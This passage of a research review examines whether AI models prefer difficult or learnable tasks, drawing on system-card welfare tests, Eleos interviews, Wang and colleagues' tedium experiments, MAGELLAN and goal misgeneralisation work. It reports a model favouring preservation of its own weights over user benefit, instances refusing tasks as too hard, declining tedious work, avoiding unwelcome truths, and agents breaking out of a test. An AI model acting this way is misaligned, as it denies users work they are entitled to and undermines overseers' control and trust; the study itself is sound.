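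For tasks that have right answers, the range of difficulty affects how to interpret a correlation between difficulty and preference. Mythos Preview probably handles most everyday requests well, so in a set built largely from them, a harder task is usually one where its success rate has dropped from nearly 1 towards one half. Over that range, a model that prefers difficult tasks and one that prefers learnable tasks would both favour the harder ones, so both would produce a positive correlation. Only tasks that the model nearly always fails would distinguish the two preferences.

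### How much the wording matters

Anthropic reran the tournament with other prompts. One was a casual paraphrase that didn't require the model to do the task it picked. Another described a shared queue in which other agents would complete whatever was left over. Three more asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful.

The rankings other than the "helpful" one correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.89. Dropping the work therefore made only a modest difference, at least for a model choosing between two described tasks. The helpfulness ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the preference ranking. Mythos Preview evidently distinguished the task it would pick from the one that would do the most good, so its preferences do not simply reflect the helpfulness that developers train for.

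The wording mattered more when the choice concerned the model's own situation. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between a change the model had suggested, such as a way to keep its weights after retirement, and a small benefit to a user, such as a few hours saved. It chose the change 59% of the time when the question was plain, and more than 80% of the time when the prompt mentioned Anthropic's welfare team. The model was choosing between described situations and had no work to do.

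The researchers also used probes to measure activity inside the models associated with emotion words. Across four Claude models, task ratings correlated with activity linked to high arousal at 0.35 to 0.43. The correlation with pleasant as opposed to unpleasant emotion ranged from −0.14 to +0.22. In Mythos Preview, "awestruck" had the strongest positive correlation with the ratings and "indifferent" the strongest negative one. Anthropic takes this as a sign of heightened engagement, not necessarily of positive feeling. The results are evidence that the choices have some consistent internal counterpart, but they don't show what training produced it.

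### Reports that don't match choices

Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that assessed the model's welfare, reached a different result about complexity. It conducted 259 interviews with two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview and also ran automated tests. The model reported its task preferences fairly consistently, but among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks, but then did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. Eleos describes these mismatches as weak but reliable. Anthropic corrected its summary of the findings a day after publishing the card, to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

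This appears to contradict Anthropic's tournament, in which the same model leaned towards difficult tasks when it had to do them. Differences in the model versions and tasks could explain the gap. Eleos tested intermediate versions, while Anthropic's results come from the final one unless the card notes otherwise. Eleos's finding also covers only harmless tasks, while Anthropic's set includes harmful ones, which every Claude model ranked lowest. If the judge rated many harmful requests as easy, avoiding them would have raised the correlation with difficulty even if the model had no preference for difficult tasks. Anthropic could check this by recomputing the correlation without the harmful tasks.

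Until then, the safest reading is that the preference for difficulty is real in Anthropic's task set but may not appear in others. The Eleos result also adds to the evidence that questionnaires poorly predict what a model will choose.

Eleos also found behavior that a forced choice would miss. One version of the model had volunteered that it disliked writing upbeat corporate prose, but it wrote some without protest when told to. When told that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks but not other mundane ones. Ordinary requests reveal little about the model's preferences because it complies either way. A disposition inherited from training could likewise show up only when the user is indifferent.

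The evidence on how Mythos Preview treats hard problems at work is mixed. Several Anthropic staff reported instances that gave up on a task as too difficult and refused to continue, even after several exchanges with the user. But when a software tool returned no output in a test, the model tried 847 times to get round the fault. On an inequality that nobody can prove, it settled on a trivial special case and reworked that approach 56 times. A model that seeks learnable problems would leave a hopeless one, though in these cases the model had been assigned the problem and could not choose another. Its persistence could come from a learnability curriculum, which gives no practice on hopeless problems, or from a long habit of following instructions.

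### Changing the difficulty and nothing else

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes a better-controlled test. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards, and the preference tests used Mythos 5.1. Anthropic generated families of tasks that differed in only one property, then measured how often the model preferred each one to a fixed set of reference tasks. The slope of that win rate against the property shows how much the property itself affects the model's preferences, which a correlation across thousands of mixed tasks can't show.

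When the task properties were separated, difficulty mattered only a little. Mythos 5.1 slightly preferred harder tasks, less clearly than Mythos 5 had. The largest effect that held across models was an aversion to harmful tasks. Mythos 5.1 also strongly preferred tasks that involve inventing something instead of reproducing existing knowledge, a property Anthropic calls generativity. This preference kept growing up to the top of the generativity scale, as it did for Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 also preferred high-stakes tasks and tasks that gave it a say in the outcome. It slightly preferred being free to choose the method even when the end product was fixed.

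If Mythos Preview resembled its successors, much of its apparent preference for difficult tasks was probably a preference for invention. The experiment with invented languages is consistent with this. But the controlled test covers later models, and nobody has published a test that separates difficulty in the same way from Eleos's categories of complex and simple tasks.

At the top of the difficulty scale, Mythos 5.1's preference weakened, and it disliked the hardest tasks more than Mythos 5 did. A model that seeks learnable problems should produce a curve that rises and then falls when its preference is plotted against its own success rate, but here preference is plotted against difficulty as set and judged from outside the model. The made-up figures below show one preference curve and two ways its difficulty levels could relate to a model's actual performance.

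| Difficulty level | Win rate against reference tasks | Success rate, strong model | Success rate, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 60% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.05 |

For the weaker model, learnability peaks at level 8 and falls to about 0.05 at level 10, so the preference curve fits learnability-seeking. For the strong model, learnability is 0.02 at level 8 and 0.16 at level 10. A strong model that sought learnability would prefer the hardest tasks, but the preference curve falls at those levels. Without the success rates, the shape of the curve isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

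Mythos 5.1 outperformed Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, but it disliked the hardest tasks more. This is weak evidence against learnability-seeking. If Mythos 5 disliked the hardest tasks because it nearly always failed them, a more capable successor that sought learnability should have disliked them less, since its success rate on them would have been closer to one half. However, the difference between the curves is small, and the two models may differ in many other parts of their training.

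The 5.1 model's favourite tasks had also shifted. Like Mythos 5, it favoured questions about AI alignment and introspection, and mathematics with a deadline, but urgent requests for personal and creative help had replaced inventing languages among its favourites. Anthropic noted when it released Mythos 5 that the model preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8. Specific tastes seem to change within months, while the aversion to harm and some preference for substantial work have persisted in the results published so far.

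Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The earlier system cards report task preferences in their welfare assessments. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the new card, describes few surprises in that section. A sharp reversal in those preferences is therefore unlikely, though the dislike of the hardest tasks could still have grown again.

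### Twenty models and a pile of tedious work

Anthropic tests only its own models, while Wang and colleagues tested twenty models from ten providers, ranging in ability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their clearest result is about boring work.

In each trial, a model chose between two versions of the same job, one with twice as many items as the other, and then did the one it chose. Three of the jobs were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically, and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Three were creative: solving crossword clues, writing one-sentence metaphors, and inventing joke expansions of acronyms. For most jobs, the choices ranged from 5 or 10 items to 80 or 160. Each model went through 900 trials.

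Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative jobs at the same output length to separate the effect of tedium from a general tendency to choose shorter output. Models usually chose the short version more often when the job was tedious. This gap was larger for models that scored higher on a general index of ability. The correlation was 0.83 for the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58, which was not statistically significant, for the nine that don't. Among the models that always reason, the gap grew partly because higher-scoring models also chose the long version of creative jobs more often.

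Tedium aversion seems similar to learnability-seeking, since both lead a model away from work it has mastered. The test can't directly distinguish them because nobody measured success rates, but which list is more learnable depends on the model's accuracy per item. Suppose a list counts as right only if every item is right. A model that gets each item right 99% of the time completes 80 items without error 45% of the time and 160 items 20% of the time, so the shorter list is more learnable. If the model gets each item right 99.9% of the time, the figures are 92% and 85%, and the longer list is more learnable.

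As models become more accurate, learnability-seeking should push them towards the longer list, but they moved towards the shorter one. An aversion to repetitive work, or to effort without variety, explains this result better. The prediction assumes that models treat a whole list as one problem, which they might not.

### Questions and occupations

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions were real ones from Quora. Models preferred explaining concepts and troubleshooting to recommending products or making ethical judgments. The gap between the most and least popular categories typically exceeded 600 Elo points, and a 600-point gap means a 97% chance that the model picks the more popular category. The researchers also estimated how much individual features of a question affected the choice. The last column uses the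 Elo formula to convert their pooled estimates into a chance of selection.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of selection over a question that differs only in this feature |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could help a great deal | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene wording | −463 | 7% |

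Models also preferred well-written questions and questions from askers who seemed sophisticated. Research-level tasks usually come with careful, technical descriptions, so a model that seems to prefer difficult tasks could be responding to the writing instead. The tournament did not control for writing quality, though Anthropic's controlled families may.

Wang and colleagues call the aversion to unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". Earlier models flattered their users, while these models avoid questions with unwelcome answers when they have a choice. A model with this habit would choose some difficult questions less often for reasons unrelated to its chance of success.

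The third experiment used tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work across nine sectors. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical services and avoided real estate, retail and finance. They agreed with each other less on these tasks than on the questions, with typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 compared with 0.79. To save money, the researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this when they chose.

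Across the experiments, more capable models tended to have more consistent preferences. On the Quora questions, the probability that three options formed a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, fell with ability (correlation −0.67), and the strength of preferences rose (0.51). On GDPval, the trend in consistency was no longer significant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the screen. Greater consistency may also explain part of Anthropic's finding that the preference for harder tasks grows with capability. A model that chooses erratically shows weak correlations with every property of a task, so the correlation with difficulty can grow as choices become less noisy, even if what the model favours stays the same.

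### Free time

Wang and colleagues also tested the models without assigning them a task. In one setting, each model wrote twenty essays on subjects of its choice. A language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". Memory was the most common theme, with 38 essays, followed by attention with 28. Silence, stillness and imperfection were also common. Few models wrote anything instructive, though deployed models mostly instruct people.

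The models behaved less alike when given a command line, web search and up to ten turns of "free time". Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw Mandelbrot sets and simulate Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 often got confused by the tools and stopped early. More capable models made more tool calls (correlation 0.65) and covered more distinct topics in a session (0.56).

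Programs for the Mandelbrot set and the Game of Life are standard exercises that a strong model probably writes correctly nearly every time. Given a computer and no instructions, a model that seeks learnable problems would be expected to choose something it might fail at. Reading the news is closer to information-seeking, and the wider range of topics among capable models might be too. These free choices show no sign of learnability-seeking, but the conditions weren't well suited to bringing it out. The phrase "free time" suggests hobbies and reflection, since people write about free time that way, and ten turns leave little room for a hard project.

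### Whether preferences carry over into work

Wang and colleagues, citing Slama and colleagues (2026), suggest that models might steer conversations towards tasks they prefer or put less effort into others. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who used models' preferences as an incentive for better work and found no reliable effect. A model's ranking of tasks may therefore predict which task it picks much better than it predicts how hard the model works on that task.

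Some preferences may also belong only to a persona, the character that a model takes on in conversation. Wang and colleagues count work by Gilg and colleagues (2026), on preferences that vary with the persona, among recent studies suggesting that models largely behave like the character they are imitating. Wang and colleagues' own results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of that idea, since a helpful assistant shouldn't mind sorting words. The idea could still be right if the character comes more from bright, easily bored people in the training text than from the assistant that developers had in mind. Researchers testing for inheritance should therefore repeat any test under several personas. If a preference for moderately hard problems disappeared when the model played a bookkeeper, it would be a feature of the usual character and not the stable disposition that the definition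 requires.

### What else could have produced these preferences

Training text can change a model's choices without any reward. *Social Priors* trained copies of one open model on documents about the same 1,625 situations in which people use AI, changing only the motive that the documents gave the users. Each copy then played a game in which it could send up to $10 to another player, who might return some. When the other player had exploited others in ten earlier exchanges, copies that had read about helpful users sent about $4.30, while copies that had read about exploitative users sent 8 cents. The models' stated beliefs shifted even when the hostile documents made up only 1% of the training text.

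*Social Priors* concerns trust rather than curricula, but if pretraining text can set how much a model trusts strangers, it could plausibly also set which tasks a model picks. That text is full of praise for people who take on a worthy challenge, and it now includes a good deal about what Claude and other models like. One indirect way a curriculum might influence a model's choices is through published accounts of training, which would be hard to distinguish from the influence of other pretraining text.

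Character training could explain the Claude results at least as well. Anthropic trains its models towards a written constitution that describes the character it wants them to have. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's behaviour and stated beliefs closely reflected the part of the constitution on Claude's nature, and that the model described its identity in terms of its values, especially curiosity, honesty and care. Such training might lead a model to favour novel, open-ended tasks as part of that character. It would also explain why the model reports liking complex tasks more reliably than it chooses them, since the model would have learned to describe this preference at least as well as to act on it.

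Influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to an output, could test this. Anthropic used them to investigate why Mythos Preview hedged so much about its own experiences, and often traced the hedging to character-related training data. Nobody appears to have used them to trace models' choice of difficult or inventive tasks to training data.

Some of the models' preferences reflect their reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues find it unsurprising that models favour technical work on GDPval, given how much training they get in coding. But models don't always prefer the kinds of tasks they trained on. They often avoid tedious jobs that earned them rewards in training, and on the Quora questions they preferred explaining concepts to tasks that resemble coding.

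A learnability curriculum drops problems once the model masters them. It would drop short sorting jobs early, so a model trained on it might come to avoid them. But it would also favour long lists on which the model still made mistakes, and capable models avoided those most.

None of the experiments includes a comparison that could isolate the cause. Wang and colleagues did not have versions of their models from before the later training. Base versions of some of the weaker models, including Llama 3.1 8B, are public, but a base model only continues text and would need examples in its prompt to make recognisable choices. The twenty models also include DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, which share a base model. A preference found in only one of them would have to come from later training or from differences in how the two models generate answers. Isolating the effect of the curriculum would still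 require copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on it.

Measuring success would be much easier. Anthropic's models had to complete the tasks they picked, so for tasks with checkable answers, a grader could mark repeated attempts, and preference could then be plotted against the model's own success rate. Learnability-seeking would become a serious explanation if the preference of Mythos 5.1 peaked at a success rate near one half and the peak moved to harder tasks in the next, more capable release. It would not if the preference followed novelty regardless of success rate.

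## Autonomy and goal formation

If such measurements showed that a deployed model prefers problems it solves about half the time, or situations that reduce its uncertainty, the consequences would depend on how much the model gets to decide.

| Grade of autonomy | Who supplies the options | Who picks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing assigned tasks | User | User | The model fixes the bug that a user reports |
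| Preferring some of the tasks on offer | User | Model | The model picks one of five reported bugs |
| Setting its own tasks | Model | Model | The model fixes the bug, then decides to redesign the tests |

When a model is assigned a task, its preferences can affect little more than the method it chooses. Claude and other models ranked tasks they were offered. The "free time" sessions came closest to letting models set their own tasks, but even then a prompt asked them to fill the time. R-Zero's Challenger invents problems, but only when the training code prompts it to.

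Users can move a model up this scale without meaning to. "Fix this bug" gives the model one task, while "keep improving our website" leaves it to decide what counts as an improvement and when to stop. Molinaro and colleagues note that people increasingly use models to choose goals as well as reach them.

### Agents built to set their own goals

One branch of research deliberately designs agents to set their own goals. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call agents that generate and pursue their own goals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". They borrow a definition from psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. For a reinforcement learning agent, they define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact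 description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For the goal "put the red block on the blue one", z could be an encoding of that sentence and R a check that returns 1 when the blocks are in place.

By this standard, the early curiosity agents were not autotelic. Schmidhuber's controller and the play-mat robot earned rewards for better predictions, without representing any goal. An autotelic agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, scores its own attempt with R and updates itself. The goal sampler, which picks the goals, often favours those of intermediate difficulty or high learning progress.

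The general algorithm that Colas and colleagues give updates the goal sampler during training, along with everything else, but it returns only the policy, the goal descriptions and the reward function. The researchers look forward to setting the trained agents' goals themselves. So even a system designed to set its own goals can end up doing assigned tasks.

Whether a system counts as autotelic can also depend on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, starts each training episode by selecting how to weigh curiosity against the game's score. Its designers treated this selection as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if one counts the selection as part of the agent, even though its behaviour is the same. For the question of whether a language model inherits its curriculum's preference for learnable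 problems, the relevant boundary is around the weights that developers deploy.

### How MAGELLAN chooses a goal

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. The model acts in Little-Zoo, a text world of furniture, seeds, baby animals and water. To grow a lion, it must water a seed, feed the grown plant to a baby herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion. This takes at least ten actions, and the model is allowed fifteen.

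In the main experiment, 80% of the 25,000 Little-Zoo goals were impossible, for instance because the scene contained no water. Only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, so a program that drew goals at random would rarely attempt one.

MAGELLAN therefore predicts which goals are worth practising. A second version of the language model, the competence estimator, reads the goal and the scene and outputs a probability of success. The program saves the last 100 versions of this estimator and measures learning progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the newest and oldest versions' predictions. The share of goals it picks at random falls from 100% to 20%, and it picks the rest with probability proportional to their learning progress. These made-up numbers illustrate the rule for four goals late in training.

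| Goal | Old prediction | New prediction | Learning progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a desk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 5% |
| Grow a carrot | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 37% |
| Grow a cow | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 53% |
| Grow a lion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The model then attempts the goal. The result trains the policy, which receives a reward of 1 for success, and the estimator, which learns to predict results. Gaven and colleagues ran 500,000 attempts with each of eight random seeds. Among methods without hand-made groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached a 90% success rate in every category. A method with such groups, one of which contained all the impossible goals, learned faster.

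The estimator also worked on unseen goals. Its average error on these was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracks each goal separately, though its error for carnivores was 0.30. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small model and controlled setting to open-ended learning in the real world.

They describe the language-model agent as choosing its own goals, which is fair in the broad sense of "agent". But a fixed formula picks each goal before the policy receives it. The policy and the estimator start from the same language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. Training never rewards the policy for choosing good goals, so a developer who deployed only the policy would get a model that does assigned tasks.

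If all the parts were deployed, the system would still choose problems, but the choices would lose their basis because a model with fixed weights makes no new progress. The formula would either keep using outdated estimates or, once every saved version of the estimator was the same, pick only at random.

MAGELLAN shows that a language model can learn to predict its own success from the text of a problem, which is one of the abilities that learnability-seeking would need. In one variant, the policy and the estimator shared an adapter, so the same weights did both jobs, but training was less stable. If developers still combined the two for efficiency, the model that acts could use knowledge of what is learnable.

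### What happens when instructions run out

Such a disposition would be a concern when an agent has finished what the user asked for and still has time, tools and permission to continue. If the user's instructions don't determine its next action, and the model tends to favour unsolved but solvable problems, that tendency will determine it, and the model will be working towards something no user chose.

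*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) uses the term *homungoalus* for the regress that arises from explaining each goal by a higher goal. The paper ends the regress with an objective, a fixed principle such as exploration or survival that no higher goal explains. A stable disposition could play a similar part in a deployed model, though the model would be acting on a tendency preserved by its fixed weights, not maximising a reward.

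Seeking learnable problems would give a model goals more persistently than most preferences would. A preference for tidy code is satisfied once the code is tidy, but a model that seeks learnable problems would have no such stopping point. Once it solves a problem, that problem is no longer uncertain within the conversation, so the model would move on to another. An information-seeking model would likewise keep moving on, because a fact it already knows gives it no new information.

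### Preferences and commitments

The first objection to this argument is that a preference among options is not yet a goal pursued over time. The psychological definition of a goal requires commitment, and a model that picks the medium problem from 55% of menus, in a separate conversation each time, has shown none. To show commitment, it would have to return to the same problem after an interruption, or give something up to keep working on it. To have a goal, it would also need its own test of success, the R in Colas and colleagues' pair.

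The reply is strong for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. It is weaker for an agent that runs in a loop, where a program repeatedly prompts it for the next step and a file carries its plans forward, because the file supplies the persistence that the model lacks. A small bias can also add up. If at each of 50 steps the agent has a 5% chance of taking up an interesting side problem instead of the user's next priority, the chance that it never does so is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

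Whether an agent keeps pursuing a project it set for itself depends as much on the surrounding software as on the model. An agent that reports to its user after every task would lose the project at the next message, while one that reviews its own list of open questions every morning might pursue it for weeks.

### Information as a means

The other reply is that a capable agent can seek information without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose an agent must choose between two repairs. The right one earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and the agent's best guess is right 60% of the time, so guessing earns 6 points on average. A test that identifies the right repair but deducts 1 point raises the average to 9, so the agent should run it. Running the test looks just like curiosity, but once the repair works, the agent should skip the test because it would still deduct 1 point and could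 not improve the result.

Nate Soares's essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes curiosity as something people enjoy for its own sake, as a drive that evolution installed, and as a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and looking into it. Soares argues that an AI that achieves difficult things probably needs the behaviours but won't necessarily value curiosity for its own sake.

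A commenter on the essay adds that training produces curiosity only where curiosity increases reward. The environment must contain something unpredictable that the agent can exploit, and the agent must live long enough, and remember enough, for what it learns to make up for the effort of exploring. Many copies of one network that pool their experience can often explore by simple random variation instead, much like MAGELLAN's random picks. A deployed model's conversations are mostly short and its weights are fixed, so on this view its training did little to make it value information beyond the task. Agents that learn on long projects and keep notes between them would meet more of these conditions.

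Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher who focuses on brain algorithms, argues that a curiosity drive, by which he means a term in the reward function, might be temporary. In comments on a dialogue between Soares and Ronny Fernandez about the kinds of minds that machine learning is likely to find, he says the drive is probably essential early in reinforcement learning, when the agent can't yet work out what is worth knowing. Once the agent can reason about its own ignorance, he thinks developers could plausibly switch the drive off without harming the agent's abilities. Byrnes points out that people will read a very boring book because they need what is in it, even though their curiosity pulls them away.

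Another commenter objected that an AI without curiosity would fail to update when circumstances change. Byrnes compares this to insisting that a chess program needs a built-in urge to protect its queen. AlphaZero had no such urge, but it learned when to protect its queen by playing against itself. Byrnes also thinks a curiosity drive is harmful if it stays on, because an AI that cared about a person in a burning house might also be curious about how people behave when they are on fire.

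In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes discusses future agents that learn by reinforcement from a reward function their developers write by hand. Byrnes treats aligning such agents as a different and much harder problem than aligning today's language models. Byrnes also observes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, that a deployed language model receives no reinforcement learning reward. But a habit instilled by a curiosity bonus during training could remain in the weights, and a habit that developers trained as a means to an end can persist where it no longer serves that purpose.

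### How a trained tendency can outlast its purpose

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) documented this kind of failure in agents trained on games with program-generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran skilfully past it to the end. They had learned to run right, which had worked as well as seeking the coin in every training level.

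*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in new conditions. In capability misgeneralisation, the agent becomes incompetent, like a runner that falls into every pit. In goal misgeneralisation, it competently pursues something other than the intended goal. For an agent that plans ahead, predicting the effects of its actions more accurately should reduce the first problem but could worsen the second, since the agent would get better at reaching the wrong goal. Extra training that makes a model more capable might therefore leave an unwanted preference intact and make the model better at acting on it.

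*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) summarises work by Langosco and colleagues, in which goal misgeneralisation can occur when either the training environment lacks variety or a substitute goal coincides with the intended one during training and diverges from it later. A bonus for information fits the second condition well. The dialogue teacher earned reward for discovering how a student liked to learn, which usually also helped the lesson. A user who wants one date from history doesn't need to be asked how they like to learn, and a model that fluently asked anyway would be misgeneralising its goal.

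Absolute Zero's problem writer is a better candidate for coming to seek learnable problems than a model trained on a learnability curriculum, because the writer picks problems during training and the curriculum-trained model never does.

The choice of training problems can nonetheless affect which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared two ways of choosing levels in simple grid worlds. Drawing levels at random produced goal misgeneralisation, which became less common when levels were chosen by regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and what the agent earns.

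If the coin in CoinRun is somewhere other than the right end in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right still collects it 99% of the time. Its average reward is almost perfect, so training does little to change it. On the other levels, its regret is as large as possible. A program that selects levels with high regret will keep presenting those levels until the agent learns to go for the coin.

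LILO's score would be less dependable for this purpose. If the agent never reaches a misplaced coin, its success rate p is 0, so learnability is also 0 and the program would discard the levels that expose the mistake. If it reaches the coin one time in twenty, learnability is about 0.05, and these levels would rank above the ones it always solves, which score 0, but only if at least one of the eight attempts succeeds. A curriculum built on learnability could therefore preserve a mistaken goal that had another cause.

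Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels can reduce the problem. For a curiosity habit, the equivalent would be adding tasks where exploring only hurts performance, so that the model learns when to leave a question alone.

### What it would mean for users

A coding agent might have twenty reported bugs and time to fix ten. If it prefers problems it might fail at, it could spend an hour on a rare timing fault and skip an easily fixed bug that stops customers from paying. The user may see only a plausible list of completed repairs.

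Uneven effort would be harder to notice, and it would matter most in work that nobody checks. An agent that has to migrate a database and document the result might test the migration thoroughly but write thin documentation. Evidence for this in current models is weak, since Zhou and Ackerman tried to motivate models with tasks the models preferred and found no reliable effect on the models' work.

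A preference could also widen the scope of a task. An agent that looks for problems might rewrite code that already worked, and the user would have to review it. One that looks for information might open customer records that the job didn't require. This risk remains even if the agent seeks information only as a means to another goal. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reported that agents that had broken out of a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Suggestions can also do harm. Molinaro and colleagues cite Tessa, a wellness chatbot that a US eating-disorder charity suspended after it proposed weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Nothing suggests that curiosity was the cause, but the users had not asked for those goals.

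The same dispositions could be useful in other settings. Much of the skill in research is finding a question that is open but within reach. Suppose an easy result is worth 1, a moderately hard one 4 and a famous unsolved one 100, and the model's chances of success are 95%, 50% and zero. The expected values are 0.95, 2 and 0, so the moderately hard problem, which is the learnable one, is the best choice. A learnability-seeker would also be quicker to drop a hopeless line of work, such as Mythos Preview's attempts to get round a broken tool. But if the moderately hard result were worth only 1, the easy problem would be the better choice, and a learnability-seeker would still pick the harder one because it chooses by its success rate, which need not match what anyone needs.

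This mismatch is more serious when many copies of one model choose research problems. Human researchers differ in what they find hard, so those who seek a challenge work on many different problems. Copies of one model have the same success rates and would tend to choose the same problems. Molinaro and colleagues found little variation between runs of the same model in their potion game, and they warn that models built into automated science could eventually steer research away from human objectives.

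A more everyday benefit of information-seeking is that the model asks questions earlier. If there is a 30% chance that it has misunderstood a request, and a misunderstanding would cause two hours of rework, a one-minute question saves about 35 minutes on average. A model that enjoys asking would get this benefit without doing the calculation, but it would also ask when the request was clear.

Developers can get some of the benefits without giving the model its own preference for learnable problems by having a separate rule choose tasks, as MAGELLAN does. People can read such a rule, add the user's priorities to it or turn it off. If a preference had spread through the model's weights, they would have to notice it before they could train it out.
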